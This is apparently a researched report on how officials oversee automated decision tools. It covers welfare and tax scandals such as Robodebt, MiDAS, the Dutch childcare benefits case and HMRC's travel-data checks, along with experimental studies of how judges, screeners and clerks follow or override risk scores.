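Ángeles Carmona, who led the Spanish judiciary's observatory on domestic violence, considers VioGén the best tool available for protecting women's lives. AlgorithmWatch criticizes the system but says it performs reasonably well and that almost nobody thinks victims would be better off without it. A standard form can prompt inexperienced officers to ask about danger signs they would otherwise miss, and regular reassessment can reveal that an abuser has become more dangerous.

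Killings of women by male partners in Spain fell from about 70 a year between 2003 and 2010 to fewer than 50 a year by the late 2010s. This is weak evidence that the system helped, because the count includes women who never reported abuse, and other changes in law, policing or society may have contributed. Published research on the system has been fairly positive, according to The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022), but critics object that the researchers work on the tool with the government.

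Eticas (2024), an organisation that audits algorithms, offered to examine VioGén from the inside, but the Interior Ministry did not approve the proposal in 2018. Eticas instead worked from outside with a foundation for survivors of domestic violence, using interviews and public records. An audit from the inside could compare the program's original score with the officer's decision, the protection each woman received and what happened to her afterwards. It could also check whether the files of women who died contained warnings that should have led an officer to raise the score.

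## What went wrong when benefit and tax offices relied on automated flags?

Most of the benefit and tax agencies with the worst failures had removed human review of automated flags or made it impossible to do properly. The failures seldom began with an inattentive official.

A faulty rule and political pressure to save money usually added to the damage. Separating these causes helps because a careful reviewer can catch a wrong output but cannot fix an unlawful rule or persuade a minister to give up the savings.

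### Robodebt and the income nobody earned

Australia's Robodebt scheme sent people demands for money they did not owe. The Department of Human Services used tax records to look for welfare recipients it had overpaid. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the department averaged a total taken from their tax records. This mismatch, described in Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, was at the centre of the scheme.

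Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. While on benefit, she correctly reports no earnings.

- Income for the year: 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000
- Average income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- Income she reported while on benefit: A$0
- Apparent undeclared income: 13 × A$1,000 = A$13,000

She owes nothing, because she earned all of that money before she claimed. But if her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule), the department would calculate a debt of 13 × 0.5 × A$900 = A$5,850.

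Averaging is accurate only for people who earn about the same amount all year. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this excludes many people without standard full-time hours. It also excludes many students, because the academic year doesn't match the tax year. Averaging can also hide real overpayments. If the woman had claimed benefit during the half of the year she worked and reported no income, she would have concealed A$26,000, but averaging would have attributed only A$13,000 to those months.

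The office should have checked what each person had earned in each fortnight, for example from payslips, before demanding money. Having an official review the calculation would not have been enough, because an official who saw only the yearly total could confirm that the division was correct and still approve a false debt.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, against more than 400,000 people. That is roughly A$4,000 each. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, established in August 2022, found that averaging as the department used it was neither accurate nor lawful. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

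Over-reliance is a weak explanation for Robodebt, because senior officials had heard about the legal problem before the scheme began. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the Department of Social Services told the Department of Human Services throughout January and February 2015 that the plan needed a change in the law. On 20 February, the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document which mentioned that the law might need to change. The proposal that later went to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the Royal Commission found the proposal misleading.

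The pressure was budgetary, because the government had proposed the scheme to save money. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averages. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that numerous tribunal decisions had rejected averaging in the meantime. The government continued despite evidence against averaging from another department, its critics and tribunals.

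### MiDAS and fraud findings without a reviewer

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched a US$47 million computer system called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. It processed unemployment claims and decided whether claimants had committed fraud. A state document described it as designed to work "without human intervention", according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

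Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state later re-examined some of these cases and found the system wrong in 93% of them. The cases not yet reviewed may have been easier or harder, so their error rate could differ. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* puts the number of people falsely accused at 20,000 or more. If each person had one case, at least 37% of the fraud findings were wrong.

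A fault in the data caused many of the errors. State records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a major problem with importing data into MiDAS, so the system often accused people based on incomplete information. The state's auditor general also found that MiDAS had approved and paid benefits, then reversed its own approvals, leaving people with fraud charges and demands for repayment.

An employee who opened the files might have caught some of these mistakes, particularly where a file had an obvious gap. Human review could therefore have done more good in Michigan than in Australia, where even a conscientious official would have been following an unlawful rule. Michigan's agency began requiring employees to review fraud findings before sending them out, but only shortly before the auditor general's February 2016 report.

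Michigan had strong financial reasons to pursue fraud cases. The University of Michigan STPP (2024), a science and technology policy programme, reports that the recession pushed unemployment in the state to 15.3% and left the agency owing the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a fund that consisted mostly of fines from fraud claims grew from US$3.1 million in 2011 to US$155 million, and legislators voted to use US$10 million of it to balance the state budget. This doesn't prove that anyone wanted false accusations, but an agency that keeps the fines has less reason to question a sudden rise in their number.

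Managers over-relied on MiDAS when they let a new system issue fraud accusations unsupervised. No other employee over-relied on it in those first two years, because nobody had the job of checking it. The term "over-reliance" fits less well for anything the managers did after they learned about the import fault.

### Dutch officials who had a score but no reason

From April 2013 to July 2020, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to give childcare allowance applications a risk score, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). A civil servant then had to review the families with high scores by hand.

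According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), these officials did not know why the system had given a family a high score. Amnesty is a campaign organisation that wants governments to ban such systems, so its account carries less weight than the officials' own testimony would.

If Amnesty is right, the review was very hard to do well. Suppose an application contains 20 details that could be wrong, such as the hours of care or the parents' income, and each takes three minutes to verify. An official who knows which detail looks doubtful needs three minutes, but one who sees only a high score needs an hour to check them all. Even if all 20 are correct, the official cannot tell whether the score was a mistake or the problem lies elsewhere. Many people in that position would hesitate to clear the family.

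The scores also depended on things that were not evidence of wrongdoing. The tax authority acknowledged that, from at least March 2016, a low income raised a family's score and a high income lowered it. Amnesty adds that the system flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals, and that how it learned from experience reinforced the difference.

Uneven inspections could start such a loop. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 families, and 10% of the applications from each contain mistakes. If officials inspect 900 families in the first group and 100 in the second, they will find 90 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. A program that learns from the number of mistakes found, without allowing for the number of inspections, would rate the first group as nine times as risky and send officials back to it.

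Even an accurate score would not have justified treating many of these families as frauds. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the score estimated the risk that an application was inaccurate. A parent can fill in a form wrongly without intending to deceive. According to Bouwmeester's *System failure in the digital welfare state* (2023), an estimated 26,000 recipients were wrongly treated as deliberate frauds, and many fell into financial and emotional destitution.

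Parliament investigated twice. The first inquiry took evidence under oath and titled its report *Unprecedented injustice*. The second, in 2024, examined decades of fraud policy. According to BTW Media's summary, politicians pressed for tougher enforcement, the law left agencies little room for leniency, and judges upheld harsh outcomes. Over-reliance on a score can explain why an official picked out the wrong family, but not why a court then allowed the tax authority to ruin them.

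### Polish clerks who overrode one profile in a hundred

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres asked their staff to confirm the profile a computer program assigned to each unemployed person. A clerk asked the job seeker questions from a screen, and the program gave each answer between 0 and 8 points. The total placed the person in one of several profiles, which determined what help they could apply for, as GISWatch explains.

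About 33% of unemployed people were profiled as lacking "employment potential". *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how this shut them out of most employment programmes and gave them no right of appeal. The clerk was therefore the only person who could easily correct a mistake.

Early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that clerks overrode just under one in 100 of the computer's profiles. Most clerks did not have time to consider decisions in detail, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if they departed from the computer's result.

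An override rate alone cannot show whether clerks were checking, but it does limit how many errors they could have caught. Since each override corrects at most one wrong profile:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ share of profiles that are wrong

Clerks overrode 1% of the profiles, so they could have caught every error only if 1% or fewer of the profiles were wrong. If 10% were wrong, clerks caught at most a tenth of the errors, even if every override was justified, and if 20% were wrong, they caught at most a twentieth.

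That degree of accuracy is hard to believe. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data about job seekers were unreliable, and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analysis. Clerks had little chance of spotting such faults because the government kept the scoring rules secret.

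The Ministry of Labour described the profile as advice and left the final decision to staff, but it also wanted job centres to make decisions in a more standard way. These aims conflicted, because every override made decisions less standard. A clerk who followed the computer served the second aim and took no risk with a supervisor, so clerks may have followed the program without trusting it.

### The Home Office tool and the reasons officials must give

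Officials sometimes have the power and information to reject an automated recommendation, but accepting it is less work. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what immigration officials should do next. It applies fixed rules to data on a person's nationality, health, family, criminal record and other circumstances. A caseworker then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and can sometimes put it on hold.

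Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by a campaign group, describes the procedure using heavily redacted training guides released by the Home Office. A caseworker who rejects a recommendation must choose a reason from a menu and may have to update other databases so that the case does not come back. A caseworker who accepts one does not have to give a reason. For several kinds of action, including preparing people for removal from the country, caseworkers have 20 days to reverse a rejection but only five to reverse an acceptance.

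The extra work is small, but it could still matter, since Beck and colleagues' participants rejected fewer values, both correct and incorrect ones, when they had to type a correction. A caseworker who wrongly rejects a recommendation may delay an enforcement action, while one who wrongly accepts it may help to detain or remove somebody who should be left alone. Because the second mistake is so much worse, it is a poor idea to make accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it.

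The Home Office sensibly collects caseworkers' reasons for rejecting the tool's recommendations, to find problems in its rules and data. But it gets no such information when a caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation. Asking for a short reason for acceptances too, or for a random sample of them, would reveal more of the tool's errors.

In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department says that IPIC only makes recommendations. The department says it sets no targets for how many of these staff accept, and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. It also says that staff must enter an accepted action in the main casework system before anything happens. The guide on digital reporting, in which people on immigration bail report online, supports that last point because it tells staff to set the person up themselves. The department also tests a random sample of its data and rules every year.

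The Information Commissioner accepted this explanation when deciding whether the Home Office had to publish more of the guides. That notice does not settle the later complaint about data protection. Officials can also be under pressure without an acceptance target. Privacy International points to casework backlogs, and an official with a long queue has a reason to choose the quicker button.

The case against IPIC is therefore about the design of its procedure. Privacy International quotes lawyers for people in immigration detention, who say officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons, which the procedure allows. That does not show that the recommendations were wrong or that the officials failed to read the file. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the rules are faulty, because so much of the material is secret. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) includes IPIC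 among the systems that the government is testing or using in immigration.

### The employment check that HMRC dropped

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, removed a working check on its Child Benefit flags just before it began sending far more of them. HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but many do not tell HMRC, so it began comparing its list of claimants with the Home Office's records of air travel.

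These records don't reliably show where someone lives. They come mostly from details passengers give before a journey, so they can include people who cancelled at the last minute. They also missed the return of people who flew out of the UK and came home by ferry or train. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that HMRC stopped payments to a mother in Belfast after she flew to Italy for a short trip. Northern Irish families often use Dublin Airport because its flights are cheaper, then return across a land border where nobody records them.

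*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that the Home Office had warned HMRC that travel data could not establish residence without other evidence. In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff therefore checked payroll tax records (Pay As You Earn, or PAYE) for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK. This check removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted the families or stopped their payments.

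For the full launch in August 2025, HMRC moved the PAYE check to the end of the process. Families lost their payments and then had to prove they lived in the UK.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel records searched | Previous 12 months | Previous five years |
| PAYE check | Before stopping payments | After stopping payments |
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Share of investigated matches confirmed as ineligible | 54% | 38% |

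A minister told Parliament that HMRC left out the check to "streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025). HMRC told the National Audit Office that the main reason was staffing. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.

By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed that 59% of the 23,794 claims, or about 14,000 families, were eligible. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that payments had resumed for 17,048 families by the end of December. Both figures may be right, because a payment can resume before a family is confirmed as eligible.

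When HMRC brought back a simpler PAYE check in late October, it automatically restored 5,327 payments. HMRC had stopped paying these families even though its own records contained evidence that they worked in the UK. But they were only about 38% of the eligible families, so dropping the original check does not explain most of the wrongful suspensions. The comparison is rough because the simpler check was more generous to claimants than the original.

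Most of the remaining harm came from HMRC stopping payments before asking any questions, as it had also done in the pilot. HMRC judged claims ineligible in 61% of the pilot's 3,656 enquiries, so it had stopped payments to about 1,400 families who were still eligible. Even the 61% may include some eligible families, since HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply. HMRC still considered the pilot a success, and the figures it monitored included the losses prevented and the share of cases confirmed as fraudulent. A cross-government board recommended the wider rollout, but its remit was mainly the data sharing, its legality and data protection, and did not include detailed oversight of how HMRC ran its enquiries.

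HMRC says that it did not automate these decisions and that staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment. But staff approval did not make up for the evidence HMRC had stopped collecting, because an official who has only a name and a travel record cannot tell that a family never left.

Over-reliance explains little of the decision to move the PAYE check. Operations, analysis and policy staff agreed to it at a workshop in May 2025, although HMRC already knew the limits of the travel data. No senior official was responsible for the whole project, and nobody formally assessed the risk. The switch from one year of travel records to five was accidental, and HMRC did not notice it at first because the share of claimants flagged looked the same as before. In that case, people do seem to have accepted a system's output because it looked normal.

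The pressure was again financial. HMRC expected the project to save £366 million over five years and return about £14 for every £1 spent, and the Treasury had paid for extra staff. HMRC tracked the losses it prevented but had no direct measure of what happened to eligible families, so phone calls were one of the main warnings. The calls it handled rose from a number equal to 4% of its open enquiries in the week beginning 15 September to 13% two weeks later. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, but in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, the most in any week.

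HMRC then responded much faster than the Australian government had. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, apologised, and let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK. Its project also found real overpayments, and HMRC estimates that the first rollout alone will save £60 million. The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC should keep trying new ways to find fraud, but control the risks better.

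HMRC resumed its enquiries in March 2026, opening 50 a week. It restored the PAYE check as the first step and gave families a month to prove their eligibility before stopping their payments. The month protects people the check cannot clear, such as the self-employed, who do not appear in PAYE records.

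## Do officials follow algorithms, ignore them, or pick and choose?

Officials do all three. Polish job-centre clerks changed fewer than 1% of computer-generated profiles, but the judge in a Wisconsin court experiment departed from a risk tool's recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where the judge had one. Neither figure shows whether the decisions were right. Better evidence comes from studies in which researchers knew the advice was wrong, or compared similar cases decided with and without it.

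### Algorithmic and human advice

If officials defer to machines because they are machines, they should follow an algorithm more readily than a person who gives the same advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence* that research on AI in government must take such biases seriously. They tested for them in three experiments in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs after seeing a performance prediction that other evidence contradicted. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert.

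The three experiments had 605 participants, 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants, respectively. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of them, which matches what Howard and colleagues found with labels on pairs of faces. Participants may still have given the algorithm's prediction too much weight, because people can over-rely on experts too.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, or following advice only when it fits what one already believes. The effect was about as strong with the expert's advice as with the algorithm's.

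Selective adherence did not appear among the civil servants in the third experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the then-recent Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and civil servants may differ from the earlier participants in other ways. Selective adherence therefore appeared in one of the two experiments that looked for it, and none of the three experiments found that people favoured the algorithm.

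*Algorithm appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore, however, reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm. There is also evidence of algorithm aversion, in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Both could be true if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust quickly. The Dutch participants had contrary evidence from the start.

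### How bias enters through a neutral score

A stereotype can also affect how far people shift their predictions towards a risk score. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 online workers to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Each worker read short profiles of 25 real defendants whose behaviour after release was on record. Some also saw a risk score from a program the researchers had built to resemble those used in American courts.

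Green and Chen used a threshold of 50% to count how often people wrongly predicted that a defendant would break the rules. This false positive rate was 17.7% without the program's score, 14.8% with it, and 10.1% for the program alone. Workers who were more confident did worse, and they could not tell whether the program had done well or badly on the defendants they saw. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, perhaps because people can partly see how alike two faces are but cannot see how a defendant will behave in the future.

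Green and Chen measured the score's influence with a formula much like the weight of advice, but compared workers who saw the score with workers who did not. The average influence was 0.61. When the score was lower than people's unaided predictions, its influence was about 0.6 for both black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. The practical difference was small. These higher scores raised the average prediction by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, and in one of two analyses that gap could have been due to chance.

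Workers also raised their predictions above the score in 30% of cases with black defendants and 22% with white ones. Race did not explain this difference once Green and Chen controlled for other details. Workers went higher for defendants with violent charges, more convictions or a missed court date, and the black defendants had more previous arrests, convictions and missed dates on average. The program had already counted those things, so workers were counting them twice. A court might prevent some of this by telling judges what goes into the score, but that would not stop a judge who thinks worse of black defendants from raising their predictions.

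The participants were online workers who could earn a bonus of up to two dollars, with no courtroom, lawyers or defendant in front of them. The experiment identifies ways a judge might go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often judges make these mistakes.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how trained staff responded to wrong scores in real cases. Call screeners there decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, based on the family's public records. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, it shows a "mandatory" label, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

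For some time, the tool miscalculated some of its input data, often entering a zero for families that had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

Screeners were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls displayed as 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then opened a case, or "accepted" the family for services, in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigations. The corrected scores are still only predictions, but the social workers' decisions also support the screeners' judgement.

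Screeners were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with the "mandatory" label, and 57% of those given the label by mistake. The 57% is not a rate of over-reliance, because a call can deserve an investigation without deserving the label. Screeners investigated about 45% of all calls in the study. Still, the difference of nine percentage points is modest next to the one for low scores. A record of earlier abuse gives a screener a definite reason to investigate, but to clear a family, the screener must be satisfied that nothing is wrong and then ask a supervisor to agree.

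The screeners did pay attention to the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the calls that would have been labeled "mandatory" if scored correctly, up from 58%, while the overall share of calls investigated stayed the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could hear the caller's account and open the original records, where the missing history was still visible. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. The study was retrospective, so it cannot separate these causes, and screeners who start with the tool may not do as well.

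The tool did not explain its scores or show the data behind them. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have led screeners to think they did not need to open the records.

### Judges with other priorities

Judges often disregard a risk score's recommendation because they disagree with its purpose. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below and just above the cutoff for a lighter sentence, who were similar except for the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

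The scores influenced judges, but fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one. Sentences rose for some people and fell for others, the overall use of incarceration did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find them useful.

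The judges' treatment of young offenders explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so being young raises the score substantially, but courts have long been more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, while the actual rise was 4 points. In the study's published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. A judge who rejects that trade-off understands the score, and proof that it is accurate would not change their mind.

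The effect of risk assessments also faded in Kentucky, which from 2011 required them to inform every pretrial release decision. According to research that Green and Chen describe, the tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the share who got it rose only slightly, to 35%, and then gradually fell back towards its old level.

A recommendation can nevertheless change the decisions of judges who already know the risk. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that it reduced judges' liability for mistakes, since they could point to the recommendation if someone they released committed a crime.

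Virginia's scores for sex offenders fit this explanation. The state designed them only to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders, yet sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. In interviews, many judges had said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Neither study measured judges' motives directly, but if the explanation is right, officials can follow recommendations more often without believing them more.

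### Whether overrides beat the algorithm

It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to override a tool, because a court never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Comparing only released defendants would miss the cases where the judge was wrong to detain someone.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated how detained defendants might have behaved if released, using data from a large American city where cases reached bail judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release people whom stricter judges would detain, so their cases help to fill in the missing outcomes. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to avoid mistaking a harsh judge for an accurate one.

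On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance.

The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as the others. They also overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants, so an agency that monitored only override rates could not have told the two groups apart. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm considered, while the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker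 judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

Another way to handle the missing outcomes is to show judges the tool's advice in randomly chosen cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes the first field experiment to do this, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula uses those scores to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

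Random assignment works because a judge's mistakes have two parts:

mistakes = (released without bail, then offended) + (given bail, but would have behaved)

Researchers can't observe the second part directly, but it equals the number of people who would have behaved if released without bail, minus the number who were released and did behave. Random assignment should make the number who would have behaved the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers compare them. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 people without bail in each group. With the tool's advice, 100 of them offend and 600 behave; without it, 110 offend and 590 behave. The advice has then prevented 20 mistakes, because the judge released 10 fewer people who offended and 10 more who behaved.

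Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this method to interim data from 1,891 cases.

| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The tool's advice made the judge agree with it a little more often but did not make the judge more accurate. The tool's recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, and so would decisions by a large language model.

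Different methods may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that an algorithm beats most judges. Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Wisconsin recommendations unchanged. Those recommendations called for cash bail much more often than the judge did, including more often for people who would have behaved. A higher cutoff for recommending cash bail might have produced better results from the same scores. The two studies also covered different courts and tools, so neither is enough to determine whether judges in general should make the final decision.

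*Triage Score* (2026) develops a method for evaluating and improving such scores, using data from a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah. The analysis includes the written statements that police submit to justify an arrest, so it can account for some of the information that judges read but that isn't part of the score.

### When a person and an algorithm beat both

In a 2024 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that a person and an algorithm together usually do better than the person alone, but often worse than the better of the two. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the algorithm, and to do worse than the algorithm alone when the algorithm was better. It also typically fell short of the better of the two on tasks that involved making a decision, which is what a reviewer does.

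Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose that an override always reverses a yes-or-no output, w is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the reviewer's catch rate, and f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides by mistake. Then:

change in accuracy = (w × c) − ((1 − w) × f)

A reviewer who corrects 60% of an algorithm's wrong outputs and overrides 30% of its right ones raises accuracy by 6 percentage points if the algorithm is right 60% of the time. The same reviewer lowers accuracy by 25.5 points if the algorithm is right 95% of the time, because there are many more right outputs to override.

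A reviewer improves on an algorithm's accuracy only by correcting more errors than they introduce. When an algorithm is 95% accurate, its right outputs outnumber its wrong ones 19 to 1, so the reviewer must override wrong outputs at more than 19 times the rate of right ones. In Hua and colleagues' 2024 face-matching experiment, which used a system with that accuracy, participants overrode wrong outputs at about 8 times the rate of right ones.

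As with face matches, some mistakes matter more than others. The Allegheny screeners could be worth having even if they lowered the tool's accuracy, because an unnecessary investigation does less harm than leaving a child in danger. But an agency that keeps reviewers for this reason should decide which mistakes it wants them to catch.

### Why the same remedy cannot fix them all

Blind deference, selective adherence and under-use can all defeat oversight, but in different ways. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 100 flags in each group are wrong. Three offices review the flags.

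| Office's habit | Wrong flags caught, Group A | Wrong flags caught, Group B | Right flags rejected | Decisions still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Doubts flags mainly in Group A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Rejects half of all flags at random | 50 | 50 | 900 | 1,000 |

The last two offices both have a catch rate of 50%. One leaves four times as many wrong flags uncorrected in Group B as in Group A, and the other makes five times as many mistakes as an office with no reviewers.

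Staff who accept every flag need a reason to disagree and the opportunity to do so, such as time and access to the file. Telling other staff to be more sceptical could do harm. Those who doubt flags mainly for one group might reject even more of them and widen the gap between groups, and those who already reject too many would reject more. To find selective adherence, an agency has to compare how reviewers treat the same score in different groups, then check which decisions were right.

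When staff under-use a tool, the agency should ask them why they reject its output. If they think the tool is inaccurate, results from their own cases might change their minds or prove them right. If they object to its purpose, as Virginia's judges apparently did with young offenders, somebody with authority has to decide which purpose should prevail. An agency could also restrict overrides, but Angelova and colleagues warn that no single policy suits every judge. Most of the judges they studied would have done better by following the algorithm, while the best would have done worse. A court would need to measure each judge's results before deciding whom to restrict, which is politically awkward.

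### What seems to separate good judgement from bad

Relevant expertise matters more than seniority. The best bail judges were no more experienced than other judges, and Allegheny's screeners knew how to read the records that the tool had processed incorrectly.

Evidence the algorithm lacks helps only people who can tell which of it is useful. Both groups of bail judges saw things that the algorithm could not, but the weaker judges gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which AI predictions improved radiologists' decisions, on average, only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

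Higher stakes do not reliably make people more careful. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny seems to have pushed them towards the easiest choice to defend.

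The evidence on workload is weaker because none of these field studies varied it. Polish clerks had little time and rarely disagreed with the computer, while Allegheny's screeners had time to look at the records and often disagreed. But the two groups also differed in their training, their tools and what a supervisor might say about an override, so the comparison cannot show how much time mattered.

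People's prior beliefs can determine which errors they correct, even when they are paying attention. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human mistakes had made some recommended sentences too long and others too short. Judges tended to discount the recommendations that were too long, but for violent offences they were more likely to go along with those that were too short.

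## Does long use of automated aids weaken people's own judgement?

Allegheny County's call screeners noticed many of their tool's wrong scores, but they had learned their job before the tool existed. New screeners will learn it with a score on the screen. Nobody knows whether this will make them worse at spotting wrong scores, because the evidence on lost skill is mixed and comes mostly from medicine and short online experiments.

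Automated aids may weaken human oversight in three ways that are easy to confuse. People may check less while an aid is running, a lapse in attention that could end as soon as they resume checking. They may become worse at doing the task without the aid. Or an organisation may lose the staff and knowledge it would need to work without the aid, even if no individual gets worse. Only the second and third are deskilling, which is the loss of a person's or an organisation's ability to do a task without the automated aid.

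Reviewers need unaided skill even if the system never breaks down, because they must be able to recognise a wrong output. *Ontological deskilling* gives the usual explanation for losing this skill, which is that people who delegate a task get fewer chances to repeat it, be corrected and consolidate what they know. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) distinguish losing existing skills from missing chances to acquire new ones. An experiment on beginners may therefore provide little evidence about how automation affects an officer with 20 years' experience.

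### What a fair test would compare

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a "skilling effect" that isolates what happens when people lose an aid:

skilling effect = average outcome after losing the aid − average outcome of people who never had it

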